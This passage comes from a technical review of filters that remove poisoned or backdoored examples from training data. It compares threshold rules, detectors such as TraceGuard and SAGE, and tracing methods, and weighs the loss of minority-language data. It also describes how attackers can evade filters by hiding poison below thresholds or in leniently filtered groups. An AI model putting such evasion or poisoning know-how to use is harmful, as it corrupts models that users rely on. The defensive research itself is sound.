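The reference data can also lack the groups that the filter puts at risk. If clean reference scores follow N(0,1), a threshold of 1.645 gives a false positive rate of 5%. If a minority group is missing from the reference data and its scores follow N(1.5,1), the same threshold would remove 44% of its examples. The developer would see only the 5% loss on the reference data.

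Calibration also doesn't measure recall, the share of poisoned examples that a filter catches. On four datasets with the subtle poison that Draganov and colleagues created, the word-frequency filter flagged 4.1% to 5.1% of the poisoned examples, about the same as the share of clean data it was set to flag. A developer using it would lose the expected amount of clean data and remove very little of the poison.

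### A valley between two peaks

If poisoned and clean examples have clearly different scores, a chart of the scores should have two peaks with a valley between them. GradSentry uses the lowest point of that valley as its threshold. To draw a smooth curve through the scores, it places a small bell curve at each score and averages them:

g(x) = (1 / Nh) · Σᵢ K((x − sᵢ) / h),

where N is the number of examples, sᵢ is the score of example i and K is the standard bell curve. The width is h = 1.06 · σ · N^(−1/5), where σ is the standard deviation of the scores. The method then finds the peak nearest 0 and the peak nearest 1, and looks for the lowest point between them.

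Letting the threshold adjust to the model and the data is an advantage because the best value varies with both. When Zhao and colleagues used poison labels to find the threshold with the highest F1, it was around 0.70 for Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral, 0.75 for GPT-J, and often about 0.80 for Vicuna and Pythia. It also varied between datasets, from about 0.75 on NQ to 0.82 on WebQA. GradSentry caught all the poison at every rate tested, from 1% to 90%.

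If there is no clear second peak, GradSentry uses a fixed threshold of 0.7. This will often happen when the dataset has no poison, and then every deletion is a mistake. That threshold would be about right for Mistral but too low for Pythia, where it would delete more clean examples than necessary. It is also well below the best threshold for WebQA, which may help explain why GradSentry deleted about a tenth of WebQA when the dataset had no poison.

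Clean data can also have two peaks. Suppose a dataset consists mainly of short chats but includes several thousand long proofs, and the score rises with length. A threshold at the lowest point between the peaks would then separate the chats from the proofs, and the filter would delete nearly all the proofs. The four datasets in these tests each consisted of fairly similar questions, so the tests could not reveal this problem. Very rare poison creates a different problem, because its peak may be no larger than one produced by a few unusual clean examples.

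### TraceGuard's change-point rule

*TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a filter that determines both which examples to remove and how many. It works on image-text pairs, including data for fine-tuning models that answer questions about images. The filter measures six features of each pair, such as how often a phrase in the text recurs across the dataset and whether pairs with similar images also have similar text. It uses these features to make five rankings of the examples, each from most to least suspicious.

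For each example i, let aᵢ be the number of rankings that place it in their top 10%. TraceGuard chooses one of the rankings as its base and considers removing various fractions q from the top. For each fraction, it computes

c(q) = (average of aᵢ in the top fraction q) − (average of aᵢ in the rest).

It then picks the fraction q that maximises q · (c(q) − 2), among fractions with c(q) of at least 1. The aim is to find a change point in the ranking, where examples that several rankings agree on give way to ordinary ones. Suppose c is 3.5 for the top 5%, 3.0 for the top 10% and 2.4 for the top 20%. The values of q · (c(q) − 2) are then 0.075, 0.10 and 0.08, so the filter provisionally selects the top 10%.

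TraceGuard can replace this selection in a second step. It looks for phrases that are common among the selected examples but rare elsewhere, and can form a new set from every example that contains one. It also looks for a sudden drop in the feature values near the top of a ranking. If any alternative set qualifies, TraceGuard removes the one whose average aᵢ differs most from that of the other examples.

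Across 19 combinations of attack and dataset, TraceGuard caught an average of 98.4% of the poisoned data and deleted an average of 5.4% of the clean data. It caught at least 90% of the poison every time, but the share of clean data it deleted ranged from zero in three cases to 16.2% in another. VDC, the competing filter that caught the most poison on average, caught 46.9% and deleted 23.0% of the clean data. Against models trained on the data TraceGuard kept, the attack succeeded at most 1% of the time in 13 cases and at most 10% in 17.

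Letting the data determine how much to remove was important to this result. In five attacks that Li and colleagues studied more closely, removing a fixed 5% of the data left attack success rates of 59% to 100%, compared with at most 3.2% for TraceGuard. Knowing the exact amount of poison would not have been enough either. In one test where half the data was poisoned, removing the top half of a single ranking caught only 50.8% of the poison. TraceGuard removed the same amount and caught 92.1%, because its second step changed which examples it removed.

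High recall did not always stop the attack. In one case, TraceGuard caught 91% of the poisoned examples, but the attack still succeeded 94% of the time. In a follow-up test, Li and colleagues removed only the poisoned examples that the filter had caught, and the attack succeeded 79% of the time. Removing the missed ones as well reduced that rate to 1.6%. They were evidently enough to sustain the attack, which is another reason not to treat every missed example as equally harmful.

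TraceGuard also did badly when poison was scarce. Li and colleagues tested one attack at four poison rates between zero and 5%, and each time TraceGuard deleted 10% of the data and caught none of the poison. For another attack, with 25% poison, it caught all the poison but deleted half the dataset, including a third of the clean examples. The low rates are probably more relevant to large post-training sets, because an attacker may need only a few poisoned examples.

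Li and colleagues then ran TraceGuard on unpoisoned data. They used CC3M, the web collection of images and captions, and the training and validation sets of COCO, which contains photographs with captions written by paid annotators. They also used a mix with equal numbers of examples from each of these three sets and from CIRR, where the text describes how one image differs from another.

| Source | Removed when filtered alone | Removed when part of the mixture |
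|---|---:|---:|
| CC3M | 5.0% | 41.4% |
| CIRR | Not tested | 25.8% |
| COCO, training set | 10.0% | 7.1% |
| COCO, validation set | 5.0% | 5.7% |
| Whole mixture | – | 20.0% |

The filter removed some data every time, partly because its rule still removes the smallest fraction on its list when no fraction passes the test for a change point. The filter also made mistakes when rankings agreed. In CC3M, it deleted 43% of the examples that were in the top 10% for at least three of the six features, though all of them were clean.

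The result for the mixture is more worrying, because TraceGuard removed about eight times as large a share of CC3M from it as from CC3M alone. One likely reason is that half of the mixture came from two COCO sets with similarly written captions, which together determined what the filter treated as normal. If so, this is the same effect of group size and group difference that Shekhar and colleagues found in simulations. Post-training sets are usually mixtures too, like the 17 public datasets that Chang and colleagues combined for *Rufus-Air*. The percentages for images and captions may not carry over to them, but a developer should not expect a filter tested on each source separately to behave the same way on the combined data.

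The amount of clean data lost also depended on the model used to compute the features. In one attack, TraceGuard caught all the poison with either of two image-text models, but deleted 7.4% of the clean data with one and 49.9% with the other. The rules for choosing the threshold were the same both times.

### Comparing detectors at the same false positive rate

A filter can raise its recall just by deleting more data, so it is better to compare detectors' recall after setting their thresholds to delete the same share of clean data. This adjustment isn't needed when one detector already has both higher recall and a lower false positive rate, as TraceGuard did on average compared with VDC.

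Kumar and Sahaym's retrieval study shows how much this can change the ranking of detectors. The table gives results for a collection of general-knowledge documents, with poison written by the attack's inventors.

| Detector | False positive rate at own threshold | Recall at own threshold | Recall at a 5% false positive rate |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| RAGuard | 6.5% | 80.9% | 78.4% |
| DRS | 15.4% | 14.6% | 3.0% |
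| Perplexity | 0.5% | 0% | 19.1% |

At the same false positive rate, perplexity catches six times as much poison as DRS. DRS seems better when each method uses its own threshold, because perplexity then catches nothing, but DRS reaches its 14.6% recall only by blocking many documents. At either threshold, DRS did slightly worse than removing documents at random. Kumar and Sahaym surveyed 21 published evaluations of such defences and found that 12 did not report the false positive rate at the threshold used.

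Some papers report only the area under the ROC curve, which is the probability that a random poisoned example scores higher than a random clean one. This measure doesn't depend on the threshold, so it can be high even when the filter is useless in practice. Kumar and Sahaym trained a detector that had learned to associate short medical documents with poison. When they padded the poisoned documents to a normal length with shuffled words, the area under the curve was still 0.953, where 1 is perfect. But the detector caught only 1.4% of the poison at the threshold it actually used, compared with the 67.9% it would have caught at a false positive rate of 5%.

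Detectors should be compared at a false positive rate that the developer would accept. A comparison at 5% is of limited use for a dataset with 250 poisoned examples in a million, where even a 1% rate means deleting 42 clean examples for each poisoned one. The ROC curves of two detectors can cross, so the better one at 5% may be the worse one at 0.1%. Measuring a rate that low requires a lot of clean data, since 0.1% of 1,000 examples is a single example. Comparing detectors at the same overall rate also doesn't measure the retention gap.

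### Choosing a threshold by training models

The most direct way to choose a threshold is to try several, train a model on the data each one keeps, and test the models. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) did this at Anthropic in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, using a filter meant to remove information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from pretraining data. A classifier scored each document for harmfulness, and the filter removed documents that scored above the threshold.

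Chen and colleagues pretrained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. They measured dangerous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test. To measure collateral damage, they tested the models on chemistry and biology, general knowledge, mathematics, code and prose. They chose chemistry and biology because these harmless subjects are close to the harmful ones, so scores on them would probably fall first if the filter removed too much.

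For multiple-choice tests, they expressed each result as the share of the model's advantage over random guessing that survived:

score = (accuracy with filtering − accuracy from guessing) / (accuracy without filtering − accuracy from guessing).

A score of 1 means that filtering made no difference. Plotting the score for dangerous knowledge against the score for each useful ability gave one curve per ability, with one point per threshold. At a threshold of 0.939, accuracy on WMDP fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Guessing gives 25%, so the model lost a third of its advantage over guessing (2.9 of 8.7 points). None of the tests of useful abilities showed a significant drop, though the results for mathematics were noisy, with some thresholds appearing to help and others to hurt.

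The experiment also gives a reason not to choose a filter by its detection scores alone. On artificial test documents, a prompted large model had an F1 of 0.96, and the smaller fine-tuned classifier that Chen and colleagues eventually used had 0.94. But when they combined the two in a two-step filter, dangerous knowledge in the trained model went up slightly instead of down. They suggest this happened because the artificial documents differed too much from real ones.

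A developer could use the same procedure for a poison filter in post-training, where each training run takes much less compute than pretraining. The method for measuring the filter's damage carries over well, particularly testing the abilities closest to what the filter removes. For an outlier filter, those would be abilities in rare languages and dialects and on difficult tasks, which this study did not measure separately. The filter's benefit is harder to measure. Chen and colleagues knew what knowledge they wanted to remove and could test for it, while a developer facing an unknown attack has to plant a known one and hope that the real one behaves similarly.

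A drop in ability after filtering isn't always collateral damage. In one of Li and colleagues' tests, filtering with TraceGuard lowered accuracy on clean images from 90.2% to 72.0%. Removing only the poisoned examples lowered it to 69.5%, so the loss of clean data did not cause the drop. The model had apparently also learned something useful for the test from the poisoned examples. Experimenters can separate the effect of losing clean data from the effect of losing poisoned data by training one extra model with only the planted poison removed.

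## Ways to remove fewer valid examples

Loosening a filter's threshold keeps more valid rare examples but also lets in more poisoned ones. To avoid this tradeoff, a developer has to change what the filter compares each example with, or what happens to the examples it flags.

### One threshold per group

The simplest change is to compare each example only with others from its own group. In the earlier worked example, where minority scores averaged 1.5 higher, a single threshold removed 316 of the 9,500 majority examples and 184 of the 500 minority examples. If the developer instead removes the top 5% of each group, the threshold becomes 1.64 for the majority and 3.14 for the minority, and the filter removes 475 majority examples and 25 minority examples. The total is still 500, but the minority loses 5% of its data instead of 37%.

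P and Abraham recommend such quotas for a single attribute with a few values. With several attributes, every combination of values needs its own quota. Nationality and ethnicity alone can define more than 2,000 groups, while a developer may want to flag only a few hundred examples. Combining language, dialect and skill in a post-training set would cause the same problem, because flagging 5% of a group of twelve demonstrations would mean flagging less than one.

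Their own method, FairLOF, handles several attributes at once. It modifies the local outlier factor (LOF), which measures sparseness relative to an example's neighbours, as DAO does. FairLOF multiplies the distance from an example to its k-th nearest neighbour by

1 − λ · Σ (W · D · V),

where the sum runs over the attributes. V is the share of the example's neighbours that belong to other groups, and D is its own group's share of the dataset. W is larger when ordinary LOF flags too few members of the largest group, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets the strength of the correction. An example with many neighbours from other groups therefore looks less isolated. If ordinary LOF flags too many members of the largest group, the correction changes sign.

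P and Abraham tested FairLOF on four datasets about people, with λ low enough to leave most of the flagged records unchanged. The mismatch between the groups' shares of the outliers and their shares of the dataset fell by about 30% on average. The method does little for very small groups, because D is one of the factors. With one attribute and these settings, it can reduce distances by at most 2% for a group that makes up 1% of the data.

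FairOD, by Shekhar and colleagues, changes how the detector learns. It trains an autoencoder to minimise

α · (reconstruction error) + (1 − α) · |correlation between score and group| + γ · (ranking loss within groups).

The second term pushes the groups towards equal flag rates. On its own, it would allow what Shekhar and colleagues call "laziness", where a detector equalises the rates by flagging members of one group more or less at random. To discourage this, the third term penalises the detector for changing the order in which an ordinary autoencoder ranks each group's most unusual members. On six datasets, including the tweets in AAL, FairOD brought the flag rates close together and found true outliers about as well as the ordinary autoencoder.

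A poison filter should aim to remove the same share of clean examples from each language, rather than flag the same share of all examples. If an attacker has poisoned 50 of the 500 Yoruba examples in a dataset, a filter that flags 5% of every language can remove only 25 Yoruba examples, so at least half the poison stays. A developer can't measure the loss of clean data directly without knowing which examples are clean.

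FairOD needs group labels only during training. Shekhar and colleagues consider this important because the law often forbids decisions about people that depend on their race or sex, and they reject simple quotas for the same reason. This legal objection seems weaker for a filter that selects training texts. Getting the labels at all is a more practical difficulty. Software identifies most languages well, but Deas and colleagues found that a dialect model was often wrong even when it was most confident that a document was in AAL.

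### Selection by task type and language

Developers already use group quotas when selecting the best part of a large post-training set, though to improve quality rather than security. *Stratified Selective Sampling for Instruction Tuning with Dedicated Scoring Strategy* (Mirza, Weber and Küch, 2025) sorted 707,000 examples into seven types of task, such as mathematics, coding and extraction. It scored quality differently for each type, for instance by checking every step of a mathematical solution and having a model review and correct code. It multiplied the quality score by a difficulty score, which favours hard examples instead of penalising them.

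The selection method set a fixed quota for each type of example. Within each type, it divided the examples into as many clusters as the quota had places, took the highest-scoring example from each cluster, and filled any remaining places with the next-highest-scoring examples. Across five models and 13 benchmarks, training on 100,000 examples chosen this way gave better average results than training on all 707,000.

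The quotas did not always help. Mirza and colleagues also built a pool of 366,000 examples in which two of the seven types made up nearly all of it. Their method restored the balance between types, but the resulting model was no better than one trained on a random sample. They tested only one kind of imbalance, and seven types are too few to protect most rare skills. The method also discards any cluster whose best example falls below a cutoff, which could eliminate a skill that the scorer rates inaccurately.

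*LangGPS* applies a quota to each language. Ye, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LangGPS*, score an example by how clearly a model's internal representation separates it from other languages:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

The score compares a, an example's average distance to others in the same language, with b, its average distance to examples in the nearest other language. An example with a = 4 and b = 10 scores 0.6, while one with a = 7 and b = 8 scores about 0.13. The method keeps the same percentage of top-scoring examples in each language, then applies an ordinary selection method to them. In tests covering 22 languages, adding this filtering step improved existing selection methods, especially on comprehension tasks and in languages with little data.

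The quota keeps the first step from removing one language's examples at a higher rate than another's, but it doesn't protect every kind of speaker. For example, a question that switches between Spanish and English is likely to score low in either language. Ye and colleagues found that low-scoring examples can help a model connect languages, so removing them can also harm the model.

*M-DaQ*, the method for 18 languages described earlier, has no quota per language. It first takes the examples with the highest quality scores from the whole dataset. For every six of these, it adds one example for variety from a cluster not yet represented. A language that the scorer consistently underrates could therefore lose most of its examples in the first step and regain only a few in the second.

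### Verified examples

Another approach is to check a small number of examples carefully and compare the rest with them. Many defences need a clean set like this, but finding one inside an untrusted dataset is difficult. In *Meta-Sift*, Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) tested a detector for image data that relied on 100 clean images. It caught 99.95% of the poisoned images when all 100 were clean, but only 3.11% when one was poisoned.

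They then used five outlier scores to pick the 1,000 most normal-looking images from poisoned versions of CIFAR-10. None of the scores was reliable, and several did worse than random selection against at least one attack. In one case, poisoned images scored as more normal than clean ones, so all 100 images picked from the attacked class were poisoned, while a random pick would have been 90% clean.

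Meta-Sift looks for a way to split the dataset so that a model trained on one part does as badly as possible on the other. This relies on poisoned data following different patterns from clean data. The method produced entirely clean base sets under a wide range of attacks. But it only has to find a small clean subset, so it can succeed while leaving out every rare group.

SAGE uses verified poison as well as verified clean data. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, started with 22 verified CIFAR-10 images, two clean ones from each of the ten classes and two poisoned ones. They trained a network on a different image collection to place similar images close together, then scored every other image x by

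ĝ(x) = Σⱼ gⱼ · exp(τ · sim(x, j)) / Σⱼ exp(τ · sim(x, j)),

where j runs over the verified images, gⱼ is 1 for a poisoned image and 0 for a clean one, sim measures similarity and τ controls how much the closest matches count. SAGE removes an image if the score is at least 0.5. An image equally unlike all 22 verified ones scores 2/22, or about 0.09, and stays in the dataset. This is a real advantage over an outlier filter, because SAGE does not remove an image just for being unusual.

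The dataset had 50,000 images, 500 of them poisoned so that the trained model would misclassify one chosen picture. Across nine combinations of attack and strength, SAGE caught an average of 480 to 500 of the poisoned images and deleted 272 to 506 clean ones, or 0.6% to 1.0% of the clean data. The table compares SAGE with other defences against one attack. Deep k-NN deletes an image if its label disagrees with those of its nearest neighbours, and EPIC drops images whose gradients are isolated. Meta-Sift here deletes the 1,000 lowest-ranked images, although it is not intended to be used as a filter.

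| Defence | Poisoned images caught, of 500 | Clean images deleted | Attack success | Accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| None | 0 | 0 | 95% | 94.9% |
| SAGE | 480 | 417 | 5% | 89.9% |
| Deep k-NN | 39 | 186 | 10% | 90.1% |
| Meta-Sift | 51 | 949 | 40% | 89.5% |
| EPIC | 60 | 20,115 | 5% | 87.9% |

SAGE did less well against backdoors. It reduced one attack's success rate from 91% to 13%, but another's only from 94% to 46%.

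In a separate comparison, SAGE deleted about 180 to 220 clean images when the verified clean images covered every class equally, but 1,500 to 2,200 when Han and colleagues picked the verified images at random. An image whose class has no verified example may have nothing clean close to it, so the poisoned examples have more influence. Demonstrations in a language with no verified example would presumably be at similar risk. A developer would need to check a few examples from every group worth protecting, which is far less work than checking the whole dataset.

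Someone also has to find the first poisoned examples, and the others have to resemble them. Han and colleagues point out that an attacker could make the poisoned examples more varied, though this would probably weaken the attack somewhat. They did not test this, and they did not test SAGE on text.

### Tracing bad behaviour back to the data

A developer can also wait until a model does something wrong and then look for the training examples that caused it. *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called RepT that does this for fine-tuned language models. RepT computes two lists of numbers from the prompt and the bad response, both at one of the model's layers. The first is the model's hidden state at the end of the prompt, which summarises the request. The second is the gradient at the first token of the response, which shows how that state would have to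 change to make the response more likely. RepT joins the two lists, does the same for every training example, and ranks the examples by how similar their combined lists are to the one from the bad response.

Li, Zhao and colleagues mixed poisoned examples into a cleaned version of the Alpaca instructions and fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. When the poisoned examples planted a backdoor, they made up 99.7% to 99.9% of the 250 examples that the paper's tracing method ranked highest, so deleting all 250 would remove less than one clean example on average. For harmful demonstrations without a trigger, the figure was 96.6% to 99.2%. The other tracing methods tested, which mostly use gradients of the model's weights, reached at most 8% for the backdoor and 29% for the harmful demonstrations.

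An ordinary Yoruba question would rank low in such a search unless the bad behaviour involved something similar. But the developer still has to decide how far down the list to delete, and precision among the top 250 does not show where the poison ends. The method could also flag valid data that has the same form as the poison. If an attack taught a model to refuse harmless questions about some group, legitimate refusals that open with the same words might rank high too.

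The main limit of tracing is that someone must notice the behaviour first. An attacker may already have used a backdoor before anyone notices it. Tracing is therefore better suited to cleaning up after an incident or a problem found in testing than to screening new data.

### Human review, lower weights and rewriting

A developer can have people review flagged examples before deciding whether to delete them. As a rough guide to the time needed, Zhao, Liu and colleagues' language experts took about 58 person-hours to evaluate 900 samples of model output, or just under four minutes each. At that rate, reviewing 10,000 flagged examples would take one person about 640 hours, or 16 weeks of full-time work. Reviewing only the 500 in a minority language would take about 32 hours, but the reviewer would need to read that language.

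Reviewers also make mistakes. Zeng and colleagues had 48 professional annotators look for poisoned images in sets of 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, 10% of which were poisoned. The annotators wrongly flagged 9.13% of the clean images. They missed about 11% of the poisoned images when the attack changed both image and label, but more than 86% when it changed only the image, which is close to guessing.

Suppose a flagged set of 10,000 examples contains 240 poisoned ones, roughly the mix that the earlier filter produced on a million demonstrations. At the annotators' error rates, review would delete about 890 clean examples instead of 9,760. It would also return about 26 poisoned examples to the dataset if their answers were visibly wrong, or about 206 if they looked correct, reversing most of the filter's removal of poison. Error rates for text probably differ, but plausible-looking poison should be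 hard for people to spot there too.

Instead of deleting a flagged example, the developer can reduce its influence on training by multiplying its loss by a number w between 0 and 1. With w = 0.4, 250 flagged poisoned examples would have very roughly the influence of 100, and that reduction might or might not disable a backdoor. A valid demonstration of a rare skill would keep some influence, but that may be too little if the model has only a few such demonstrations to learn from. Lowering the weight is most useful when it is unclear whether an example is poisoned, and is much worse than deletion when the example very likely is.

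A trusted language model might paraphrase each flagged prompt, keeping its subject but changing its words. This would tend to remove an odd phrase or a biblical style that serves as a trigger, but it would also tend to turn AAL into standard English. "She be working late" might become "She usually works late", which keeps the meaning but removes the grammar that the example could have taught the model being trained to understand. A careless rewrite, such as "She is working late", loses the meaning as well. Counting examples by topic would not reveal the loss of the dialect.

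It seems better to keep the prompt and replace only the response. The model would still train on AAL prompts, and any trigger in them would be paired with a harmless answer, which should weaken the backdoor. This works only if the trusted model can answer well, so it would not suit the hardest demonstrations or languages that the trusted model handles poorly.

### Poison hidden among the examples a filter spares

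The main objection to this leniency is that attackers can exploit it. If a filter uses a looser threshold for Yoruba, an attacker can write poisoned examples in Yoruba. The next table shows how much poison the thresholds from the worked example would catch.

| Language of the poison | Poison's scores | Caught by one threshold | Caught by one threshold per group |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Majority's | N(3,1) | 88% | 91% |
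| Minority's | N(3,1) | 88% | 44% |
| Minority's | N(4.5,1) | over 99% | 91% |

Switching to group thresholds halves the recall in the second row. Recall stays at 91% in the third row, where the poison is as unusual for the minority's language as the first row's poison is for the majority's. Group thresholds are therefore safe only if the poison is still unusual within the group.

Rare subjects may also be attractive targets. In experiments published in 2025, false information was easier to plant in a language model when it concerned an obscure subject rather than a well-known one, likely in part because the model had seen fewer correct statements that contradicted it. The harm can also reach people who don't write in a minority language, since an attacker can use that language to activate a backdoor.

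These points are a strong argument against exempting any group completely, because recall within that group would then be zero. They are a weaker argument against group thresholds, because attackers can also evade a single threshold by hiding poison among the most typical examples of the majority. Koh and colleagues built attacks that stayed below the threshold in this way. Strict filtering of small groups can also help an attacker. If correct examples protect a model against false ones on the same subject, deleting 37% of the clean Yoruba data makes any surviving poison more dangerous.

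The extra risk is also easier to manage in a small group. A developer could automatically delete only the examples that fail a lenient threshold, and have someone who reads the language check those that fail only the strict one. In the worked example, the reviewer would check about 160 clean minority examples, which would take about ten hours, plus any poisoned examples in the same range. An attacker could still get past both the lenient threshold and the reviewer with examples that look correct, but a strict threshold would not reliably catch those either unless they were also unusual.

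### What to report about a filter

Developers who publish a filtered dataset, and papers that propose a filter, should report how many examples of each language, dialect, task type and difficulty level the filter kept. They should give both counts and percentages, because readers need the counts to judge how precise the percentages are. If a filter keeps 15 of 20 examples, the retention rate is 75%, with a standard error of about 10 percentage points. They should also describe the method used to assign examples to groups.

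It should include the random-removal control described earlier, which the SAGE comparison lacked. In that comparison, Deep k-NN deleted only 225 of 50,000 images and left 461 of the 500 poisoned ones in place, yet attack success fell from 95% to 10% and accuracy fell by almost five points. So few deletions should not have had such large effects. The runs with and without a defence may have differed in some other way. If so, part of SAGE's apparent benefit, and most of its apparent loss of accuracy, did not come from the images it removed. A random-removal run would have helped to show whether this was the case.

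Finally, the developer should run the filter on data believed to be clean and report what it deletes, as in the tests of GraCeFul and TraceGuard. The clean data should have the same mix of languages and tasks as the data that needs filtering.
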